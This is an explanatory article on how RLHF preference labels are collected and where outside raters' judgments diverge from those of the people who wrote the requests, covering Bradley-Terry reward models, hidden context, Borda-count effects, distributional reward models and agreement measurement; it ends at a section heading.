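# Raters judging responses to requests written by other people

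## Who asks, who rates and who lives with the answer

AI assistants begin as language models, programs that predict how a text will continue. To make a model answer questions well, developers collect human judgments about which of several answers is best and train the model on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that research on how to organize this labeling typically assumes a pool of contracted professionals. These raters spend their working day comparing answers to questions they mostly had no reason of their own to ask.

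### From a choice to a trained assistant

A language model writes two or more answers to a request, a rater picks the best one, and the developer stores the choice as a preference label. The developer uses tens of thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number. The assistant then answers a new batch of requests, the reward model scores the answers without anyone having to read them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant toward answers that score high. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used an early version of this method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They also subtracted a penalty from the score when the model strayed far from its starting point, so that it would not drift into kinds of text the reward model had never seen.

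The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the canonical basis for a reward model. The probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, given request x, is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

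where r(x,A) is the score of answer A and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training runs the formula backwards: the developer adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the labels.

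The formula makes simplifying assumptions. It uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so a rater who prefers A to B and B to C should usually prefer A to C. Real choices violate both assumptions, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the basic model does not allow ties, gives an answer the same score whatever it is compared with, and combines safety, accuracy and helpfulness into one number.

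A more serious simplification for outside raters is that the score depends only on the text of the request and the answer. The formula has no symbol for the person who asked or the person who chose. If two people send the same sentence but need different answers, a reward model given only that sentence has to score any particular answer the same for both. The formula also doesn't restrict what a rater can base a choice on. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using. It can therefore reflect a wrong guess about what the person wanted.

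### Three people and one request

Suppose a woman asks an assistant for five easy dinners for her father, who lives alone. One answer gives five full recipes and a shopping list, and the other gives five meals he can make with a kettle and a microwave. A contractor in another country, rating a queue of answers, prefers the recipes because they are more thorough. The woman would have chosen the microwave meals because her father stopped using the oven after he left it on overnight. Her father, who has to eat the dinners, has his own preferences about the food.

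The woman is the requester, the person who wrote the request because she wanted the answer. The contractor is an outside rater, someone who judges answers to another person's request. The father is the beneficiary, the person whose life the answer affects. A preference label from the woman would be a requester label, and the contractor's is an outside label. The detail about the oven is hidden context, a fact that bears on which answer is better but that the rater and the reward model do not see. The contractor was not careless, since the recipes may well be the better answer on the text alone.

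The requester and the beneficiary are often the same person, as when somebody asks how to fix their own bicycle. They are different people when somebody writes on behalf of a child, a patient or a partner, or when a company writes the request and its customers read the result.

### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. Although the system is now old, its developers described their labeling arrangements in detail and acknowledged what the raters could not know. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the team hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Most of the requests came from customers trying out OpenAI's models in a web interface called the Playground, where they repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what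 they typed. For each request, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs for the formula above.

The reward model's training set held 33,207 requests. Customers had written 26,584 of them, and the contractors had made up the other 6,623, about one in five. In an earlier stage, where contractors wrote good answers by hand for the model to imitate, they also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts.

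The contractors had to infer what each writer intended from very little text. Half the requests in the reward model's training set were 64 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a quarter were 20 or fewer. OpenAI told the contractors to skip a request if the task was very unclear, but that rule doesn't catch the request about dinners for the father, which seems clear even though it leaves out information.

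Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what a user intended. Early in the project, contractors also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text. Toxic output, for example, does harm in a public chatbot but may help a person who is building a toxicity filter. The researchers replaced that question with narrower ones that a reader can mostly answer from the text itself, such as whether an answer contains sexual or violent content or denigrates a protected group. The published list of yes/no questions still includes "gives harmful advice", though, which seems to require some of the same speculation.

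In the written instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI asked contractors to judge from more than one standpoint. They judged helpfulness from the requester's standpoint, by whether an answer followed the user's intention and addressed the question the user meant to ask. When two similarly helpful answers were untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors had to decide which was more likely to harm the "end user", meaning the people most affected in the real world (roughly the beneficiary), and to mark a tie if the task did not make this clear. In borderline cases, they were to consider which output they would rather receive, which brought in their own taste. OpenAI also warned against answers that assumed context beyond the request, so an answer that guessed right about the oven might have lost marks for it. While labeling the training data, contractors had followed a different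 priority, putting helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

Ouyang and colleagues named several groups whose preferences the model learned. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they could not see the setting in which anyone would read a given answer. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The customers decided what to send in, and their interests could differ from those of their own users. For example, a company may want people to stay on its platform for longer than they want to. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets the arrangement as an extension of the designers' own judgment, citing the selection test, in which OpenAI used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*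 (2022), acknowledges that these influences do not guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had labeled none of the training data, agreed with one another about 77% of the time and also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. This is decent evidence that the result was not peculiar to the original forty contractors, but weak evidence about what the customers preferred, because both groups were reading the same short texts written by other people. If every contractor had misread a request in the same way, they could still have agreed perfectly on it.

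### Where the request came from

InstructGPT's requests came mainly from logs of what people had asked for their own purposes, and the raters never met those people. Other datasets start from public posts, requests that raters invented for the job, or requests that raters actually had. These datasets differ a good deal in who could say what a good answer would have been.

Stiennon and colleagues took posts from the discussion site Reddit, kept to forums that a general reader could follow, and paid contractors to choose between short summaries. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Before seeing the post, contractors wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which helped to expose ambiguous wording. The researchers, rather than anyone on Reddit, had asked for the machine-written summaries. Their stated goal was summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments",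 and they defined quality by how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read the original. Contractors matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time on one subset, while the researchers matched each other 73% of the time. Agreement with the researchers is a sensible check here, since they were the people who wanted the summaries and the rater had the whole post to work from. Taking the majority choice of three contractors, where enough had labeled the same pair, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

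Even so, the person who wrote the post may know things that a rater can't learn from reading it. The posters had written their own summaries, and with length held equal, the contractors preferred the larger model's summaries to these about 65% of the time. One poster, a 20-year-old man, wanted tips for a first date at the beach. He wrote that he was "a bit scared" in the post and "terrified" in his summary. A rater who checks the summary against the post could fairly call that an exaggeration, even though the man may have been terrified.

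The main example of raters inventing their own requests comes from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a language model. At each turn the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, which produced about 44,000 more comparisons. Anthropic offered ideas for what to type, such as pasting in an encyclopedia article and asking questions about it, asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or asking the assistant whether it has a family. Anthropic also instructed workers to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt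 "to either directly help me" or to draw out information that would help later.

On paper, then, the worker is both requester and rater. But a person can write a natural request without having any use for the answer, and then has little to judge the answer by. In one worked example in the instructions, a household with a cat has just got a dog. The instructions criticize a reply that asks for more detail about the pets as indirect, because the assistant can begin helping without it. That is probably right as a general rule, but an owner with a nervous old cat could mention this and might get better advice. A worker who made up the pets would have to make up the cat's temperament too, so to that worker the question can only look like a delay.

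Bai and colleagues also report that workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Someone who needed the page would eventually click the link and find it broken. Most of the labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task and so had a reason to move on without checking.

Invented requests still have some use. The crowdworker knows what they meant by their own request, whereas InstructGPT's contractors did not know what the people who wrote the requests had meant. Anyone can also check some requirements, such as whether a summary has exactly two bullet points. Workers could bring up any topic that interested them, so some of them presumably asked about things that were on their minds, but it is hard for a later reader to tell those conversations from the others.

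Agreement figures are hard to interpret here. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. When crowdworkers reviewed each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a low score could reflect either careless work or a difficult topic. On helpfulness, differences in the reward model's scores predicted very well how often workers preferred one reply to another. Bai and colleagues therefore expected other users to like the trained assistant too, provided the crowdworkers represented those users well. That condition is less likely to hold when workers invent the needs behind their requests, even if they resemble the users in every other way.

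The remaining raters choose between answers to a question they really had. *Users as Annotators* proposes collecting such labels from ordinary users, whom a developer cannot screen the way it would screen contractors.

### What to ask of a dataset's documentation

A dataset card that describes its labels only as "human preferences" leaves out nearly all of this information. Before relying on the labels, a reader should look for answers to the following questions.

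- Who wrote the requests, and did they want the answers? Many datasets may be mixtures, as InstructGPT's was, so ask for the share from each source and for a field that marks every request.
- Whom do the answers affect, apart from the person who typed? In a collection of parents' questions the children are beneficiaries, and they have typed nothing.
- What did the rater see? A final message without the earlier conversation is a different task from the whole exchange.
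- Whose standpoint did the instructions tell raters to take? Ask for the full text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions among the things that shift human judgments, along with culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the interface.
- What could a rater do when the request did not contain enough to decide? InstructGPT's contractors could skip. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the worker had marked only the weakest preference. Find out how many cases dropped out and what they were about, because the requests that depend most on the requester's circumstances may be among them.
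- How did the developer choose the raters? If agreement with its own staff was a criterion, later agreement with staff is partly a product of the hiring.
- Would the same rater give the same label again? Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when someone asks for one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.
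- How many people labeled each comparison, and with whom did the developer measure agreement? If nobody put even a small sample to the people who wrote the requests, a high figure measures only how alike the raters are.

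## Deciding whether an outside rater can judge a request

An outside rater's label is wrong for the requester when the answer the rater rejected would have served the requester, or whoever else lives with the result, better than the one the rater chose. A careful rater can produce such a label for four reasons. Developers usually respond to bad labels by hiring more raters, rewriting the instructions or recruiting experts, but each of these helps with only some of the four.

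### Four sources of error

Often the rater lacks a fact, as the contractor did who knew nothing about the father's oven.

A rater can also have all the facts and want something different from what the requester wants. Suppose someone asks for comments on a poem, and one answer is blunt while the other is gentle. The rater's choice reflects how the rater likes to hear criticism, and the poet may prefer the other answer.

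Raters also have no stake in the outcome, and people choose differently when the consequences fall on somebody else. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports a survey about an intensive cancer treatment with a 1% chance of benefit. Among healthy respondents, 10% would accept it for themselves and 21% would recommend it to patients. Among physicians, 7% would accept it and 3% would recommend it. The questions were hypothetical, but these opposite differences suggest that a developer could not correct for the missing stake by shifting every label the same way. *Physicians’ views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* describes an Israeli study in which over two thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube for themselves in advanced dementia, although many believed that the tubes prevent pneumonia and pressure sores. One explanation it offers is that physicians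 follow social norms, workplace customs and the family's wishes when deciding for patients, but feel free of these when deciding for themselves. A rater working under an employer's guidelines may be in a similar position.

Finally, the rater judges an answer before seeing the results of using it, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did with the broken web links. A requester who labels an answer on first reading it hasn't seen the results either, so that label can have the same fault.

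### What more raters, better instructions and expertise can repair

| Source of error | More raters | Better instructions | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | No help | Let raters decline to judge | An expert may notice the gap but cannot fill it |
| Different tastes or values | Show how much tastes vary, but not which one the requester has | Settle whose taste counts | Little help |
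| No stake in the outcome | Average out carelessness, but not a bias that raters share | May help, by asking raters to take the requester's place | Can change the direction of the error |
| No sight of what happens afterwards | No help | Make raters check what they can, such as links | Helps where the expert has seen similar cases turn out |

The case for adding raters comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that jurors usually see the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. They proved that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For raters, the evidence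 is the text of the request. If the text points to the wrong answer for one requester in ten, even a thousand competent raters will choose the wrong answer for that requester.

Instructions have more effect on taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose participants were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". They began with requests the researchers had supplied, so the labels for those requests record the participants' tastes. This is fine for a study of how tastes vary, but a developer who wants to know what suited the original requester needs different instructions and probably different people.

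*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that many protocols leave the criteria unstated, especially when the raters are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the labels. But experts also take shortcuts when they judge citations, so the paper suggests clear criteria and reading tools that show the relevant passage of a source. These would help raters who haven't checked the source. For raters who have checked it and still can't judge, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. They also suggest tracking how often raters choose it, since a high rate may indicate ambiguous items or unclear criteria.

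The best evidence on expert raters comes from HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians mark whether an AI system's answer meets written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines 8,526 cases in which other physicians had recorded whether the request left anything uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. Medical training seems to have prepared them for open medical questions, but not for guessing what the requester had left out. The effect is smaller than it looks, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest is unexplained, and some of it may come from individual physicians judging the same answer differently on different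 days, which nobody tested.

### Why a reward model does not learn average benefit

The errors so far occur in single labels. A reward model trained on thousands of labels can go wrong even when every label is right for the person who gave it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the model learns in that case. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, the instructions and the requester's circumstances.

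Write u(a,z) for the benefit of answer a to a person in circumstances z. The average benefit of a is the mean of u(a,z) over everybody who might send the request. Write p(a,b) for the share of labels that prefer a to b when people in all circumstances are mixed together. With n possible answers, the Borda count of a is its average share of wins:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The name comes from an election rule in which a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula gives a a higher score than b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The main step is short. Training has found the best fit when, for every answer a,

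$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

so the wins that the model predicts for each answer add up to the wins it actually had. The left side rises with r(a), and the answer with more wins therefore gets the higher score. How much anyone gained from an answer does not enter into it.

The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real datasets only approximate these conditions. The proof also includes a small penalty on large scores so that a solution always exists, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

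The Borda count can also reject an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. Suppose 60 people out of 100 rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 60% of the labels against each rival, for a total of 1.2. Y gets only 40% against X but 100% against Z, for a total of 1.4, the highest score. Suppose also that the 60 gain 3 from X and 1 from Y, while the 40 gain nothing from X and 1 from Y. X then has a higher average benefit than Y, 1.8 against 1.0, but loses to Y because Z was among the answers.

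Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, and the variation is not too oddly shaped. Small differences in mood or attention might roughly meet these conditions, but a fact that makes one answer dangerous for a few people and leaves the other answer safe does not meet them.

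Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that deterministically turns comparisons into scores can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, estimated how much average benefit can be lost. They divide the best achievable average benefit by what the trained assistant delivers, and look for the population of users that makes this ratio largest. If users would pick the better of two answers 99.3% of the time when one is as good as possible and the other as bad as possible, and each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about 2.5. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee than the best alternative they studied, and its guarantee gets much worse when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and an ordinary set of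 users may lose far less.

### A hundred people with back pain

Suppose a hundred people send the same sentence, asking how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. Answer A gives a dose. Answer B first asks about ulcers, kidney disease and blood thinners. Ninety of the people have none of these and gain 1 from getting A instead of B, because it saves them a round of questions. The other ten are at risk and lose 20. (The numbers are invented.)

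If everyone labels according to their own interest, 90% of the labels favor A. With only two answers, the reward model just has to match that share:

$$\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(A)-r(B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The average benefit of A over B is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 0.9 - 2.0 = -1.1$$

The reward model scores A clearly higher, even though A is worse on average. A is worse on average whenever the loss per person at risk is above 9, but the labels would be the same whether that loss was 2 or 2,000.

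More labels would make the developer surer of the 90% but would add no information about the 20. With 100 labels drawn at random from a large population like this one, the measured share would usually fall between 84% and 96%. With 10,000, it would usually fall between 89.4% and 90.6%, which puts the score difference between about 2.1 and 2.3. Majority voting makes things worse. If outside raters independently choose A 90% of the time and the developer keeps the majority choice of five, A wins 99.1% of the majority votes and the score difference rises to about 4.8.

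These labels came from the requesters themselves, who knew their own health, and they failed because the reward model was given only the sentence they had all typed. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its own customers. Most are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most customers but seriously harms the few who needed it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of "minority erasure" among the expected effects of RLHF.

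If the reward model's input showed who was at risk, the model could score A higher for the ninety and B higher for the ten. This would work only if requesters knew their own risk. If the ten had undiagnosed kidney disease, all hundred labels might favor A.

Standards other than average benefit are also defensible. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count gives less weight to extreme gains and losses, and that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the ibuprofen case, though, the extreme loss is a medical injury, which a developer seems to have little reason to discount.

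### Predicting a range of scores, or asking for amounts

To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts probabilities for evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the model's input affects how good the answer is. They also calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. A low r² indicates a lot of hidden context.

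They tested this on Bai and colleagues' separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two mixed together. The lower r² on the mixed labels indicated that they followed two different standards, even though the model was not given the standard used for each label.

A developer can then choose answers cautiously by comparing a low point of each distribution instead of the mean. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data rated the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The version with evenly spaced scores did so 32.1% of the time when comparing means, but 13.4% when comparing low points. It picked the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time, compared with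 68.2% for the standard model.

The method would help less with ibuprofen. To reproduce a 90% share, the mean-and-variance version needs a gap between the means of about 1.28 times the combined spread. A gap of 1.28 with a spread of 1 fits, and so does a gap of 12.8 with a spread of 10. Comparing only these two answers also doesn't show which one has the wide spread. Comparisons with other answers might, and the method could then flag A for a person to look at, but the data still wouldn't include the size of the loss.

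*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proposes measuring the size of a preference directly, by asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer. It points out that people would almost always choose a version without a spelling mistake, and would almost always choose correct health information over dangerous advice, so the two preferences look equally strong when measured by the share of people who choose each answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that these shares carry some information about strength, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a larger difference in benefit produces a more lopsided share. With ibuprofen, however, the lopsided share reflects how many people are safe taking it.

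Whitfill and Slocum collected such amounts for over 25,000 pairs from five labelers, who reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing between responses. If the hundred people with back pain gave honest amounts in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose, a reward model fitted to the average would put B ahead by 1.1, even if its input didn't show who was at risk. Outside raters who don't know about anyone's ulcer have no reason to name a large amount, so the method improves how ratings are combined but doesn't give raters the information they lack.

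### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how much of the disagreement in real datasets comes from different guesses about the requester. It examined two datasets that keep each rater's label separate: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 response pairs with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

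| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Assumptions about the user's expertise and goals | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues call the last category "complexity". In one example, a person has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants it explained. One answer mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other refers more generally to absurd consequences. The better answer depends on how much physics the person knows, which the raters had to guess.

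This cause probably matters more than the 10% figure suggests, because the figure covers only pairs where raters disagreed, and raters who all make the same wrong assumption will agree. Some disagreements about length may also come from different assumptions about the requester. One requester asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and a rater who picks the long one may be picturing somebody with no idea where to start. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about taste, which a developer can study without finding the people who wrote the requests.

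Standard reward models predicted similar score gaps for pairs that divided raters and pairs on which raters agreed. Distributional models were somewhat better at identifying divided pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance training scored 0.55 and 0.57, and Zhang and colleagues' own versions scored 0.58 to 0.65. Distributional models are therefore useful for choosing which pairs to inspect, but too weak to rely on alone.

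Automated judges, language models that pick the better answer in place of a person, named a winner about as often when raters were divided as when they agreed. On MultiPref, one did so in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues also found six ambiguous requests in another benchmark where one of the models had asked for clarification, and that model's answer lost in five of them. Six cases are very few, but answer B in the ibuprofen example also asks for clarification.

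### A short test for a request

Requests that leave out something important are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 requests from five benchmarks. It marked 76% as open to many detailed answers, 27% as having a specific answer and 18% as missing essential information, with some requests in more than one group. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the requests, just over half, needed more context. These figures are a rough guide because they come from models' judgments.

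You can test a single request by imagining several realistic people who could have sent exactly those words and checking whether the better answer changes from one to the next. If it doesn't, an outside rater with the right skills can judge from the text alone. If it does, the decision depends on how much the people who get the wrong answer would lose. A small loss may be acceptable in a default answer, but if the loss is large, the rater needs the missing fact or the option to decline.

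If someone asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational and one of two answers has a gap in its argument, they need the valid proof whether they are a student, a teacher or an engineer. The rater needs to know enough mathematics to find the gap, and extra raters help because one may catch what another missed. If both proofs are valid but one is much longer, the student and the engineer may want different ones, and the label then depends on taste.

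An outside rater can judge some parts of a cover letter but not others. The rater can check the spelling and, if the request includes the job advertisement, whether the letter addresses it. A recruiter may judge the letter's chances better than the applicant can. But if the letter includes a claim about leading a team of twelve that wasn't in the request, only the applicant knows whether it's true. Collecting separate labels for these points is better than collecting one overall preference.

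Suppose someone writes, "We fight all the time. Should I leave my husband?" One person who sends this might be afraid of him, another might have a newborn and not have slept properly in weeks, and a third might have already signed a lease on a flat. The better answer differs for each of them, a bad one could do a lot of harm, and the result may not be clear for years. An outside rater can still reject an answer that invents facts about the husband or gets the law wrong for a country the request names. If neither answer has such faults, and one encourages her to leave while the other encourages her to try counseling, the rater should mark "cannot judge".

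## Measuring and correcting the gap between raters and requesters

Imagining who else might have sent a request helps a developer find labels that could be wrong, but it doesn't show how many are wrong. To estimate that, the developer has to ask the people who wrote the requests to judge some of the same comparisons. A few hundred comparisons are enough to estimate roughly how often outside raters choose differently and in which direction. The developer can then use the requesters' choices to correct results from a much larger set of outside labels.

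### Labeling the same pairs twice

Requesters and outside raters judge the same two answers to the same request, without seeing each other's choices.

1. Draw the requests at random from the population that the large dataset represents. The requesters can be users of the assistant, or paid raters who bring requests from their own histories.
2. Show everyone the same request, answers and response scale. Hide which system wrote each answer, and randomize which one appears first.
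3. Give each pair to its requester and to at least two outside raters. Ideally, requesters act as outside raters for one another, so that the two groups contain the same kinds of people.
4. Don't mark which requests are a rater's own. Many people will recognize theirs, but a notice might make them try harder on those.
5. Some days later, show part of the pairs again to the same people, without their earlier choices.
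6. Decide how to count ties before looking at the results.

The same design works for emotional messages, where the writer knows what they felt and the outside rater has to infer it.

Suppose a developer compares two assistants, A and B, on 400 requests and gets the following labels. (The numbers are invented, and each request has one outside label to keep the table simple.)

| | Outsider chose A | Outsider chose B | Total |
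|---|---|---|---|
| Requester chose A | 166 | 42 | 208 |
| Requester chose B | 78 | 114 | 192 |
| Total | 244 | 156 | 400 |

The two groups agree on 280 pairs, or 70%. If each group had chosen A just as often but without regard to the answers, they would still have agreed on about 50.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.70 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.39.

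The table also shows that outsiders lean toward A, which neither figure shows. If both groups wanted the same answers and were equally careless, the 120 disagreements would split about evenly. Instead, outsiders chose A in 78 of them and B in 42. Overall, outsiders chose A 9 percentage points more often than requesters did, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

### Why agreement among raters is not enough

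Developers often report only how well the outside raters agree with one another. When two raters agree on a pair of responses, either both match the requester's choice or neither does, and when they disagree, exactly one of them matches it. If the raters agree on a fraction *a* of the pairs, their average agreement with the requesters can therefore be anywhere from (1 − *a*)/2 to (1 + *a*)/2.

InstructGPT's second group of contractors agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Based on that figure alone, they could have agreed with the customers who wrote the requests anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5% of the time. Low agreement among raters limits how often they can match the requester, and high agreement removes that limit without guaranteeing that they do match.

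*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of raters imagining the requester for themselves. Eight academics who work on search judged results for 43 queries from Bing's logs, with two academics to a query, and wrote down what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one judge imagined the sibling of somebody with cerebral palsy, trying to understand what the future would bring, while the other imagined a person who already knew the medical terms and only needed the link between them. Their agreement with each other and with an earlier official judge was close to chance on this query, and the actual searcher may have been neither of the people they imagined.

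Across four sets of queries, the two new judges agreed on whether a result was relevant with kappas of 0.34–0.47. Including the official judge lowered the kappas to 0.28–0.31. This drop suggests that people who work under the same instructions agree partly because of the instructions, which a developer with only the new judges' labels could not have seen. It doesn't measure the gap between raters and requesters, because the official judge hadn't typed the queries either.

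### How often requesters agree with themselves

Requesters change their minds, so nobody should expect outside raters to match them every time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small measurement of how often requesters change their minds. The study tested whether people prefer answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract recent requests and build a profile. A language model then answered each request twice, once with nine of the participant's stored memories and once with none, and the participant chose between the answers.

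Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their first choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68.0%. They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called the answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". Switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

Participants judged responses to their own requests, so these are requester labels, but the requests came from past conversations and some of the needs had probably passed. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon, which was presumably over by the time they judged the answers. The researchers also selected pairs in which the memories had made a large difference, so agreement might differ on ordinary pairs. Sampling error alone puts the true rate between about 57% and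 79%, and the real uncertainty is greater because all the labels came from only ten people. A developer should measure test-retest agreement on its own requests rather than rely on the 68% figure.

To see what such a figure implies, suppose that each requester has a settled preference on every pair and reports it correctly with probability q, with independent slips on the two occasions. The two labels match if both are right or both are wrong, so test-retest agreement is

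$$T = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If test-retest agreement T is 0.68, q is 0.8. An outside rater who shared all of the requester's preferences and slipped equally often would match 68% of the requester's labels, so test-retest agreement is a realistic upper limit for a human rater. A judge who shared those preferences and never slipped would match 80%, so averaged votes and automated predictors can exceed the test-retest figure.

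The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the participants' clear preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% consistency. Under the simple model above, a perfect predictor would reach about 85%, so the reward model may have a good deal of room to improve.

A developer can also use repeated labels to estimate how often the two groups really want different answers. Let A be the agreement between requesters and outsiders, and let T_R and T_O be the test-retest agreement of each group. The share s of pairs on which their settled preferences match follows from

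$$2s-1 = \frac{2A-1}{\sqrt{(2T_R-1)(2T_O-1)}}$$

If each group repeats its own choices 68% of the time and matches the other group's 60% of the time, then s, the share of pairs on which they really agree, is about 78%. They would really differ on the other 22%, and the rest of the 40% disagreement would be slips. This split is approximate because the calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair, whereas they are probably more common on close calls.

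*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also had GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, predict the participants' choices while showing it their memories. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the model picked the same one on 77.7% of the 291 clear-preference pairs. It matched the participants on about 58%, barely better than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the answer written without memories. It also chose the answer that used the memories more often than the participants did, on 67.2% of the pairs compared with 45.0%.

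### Google's test with query owners

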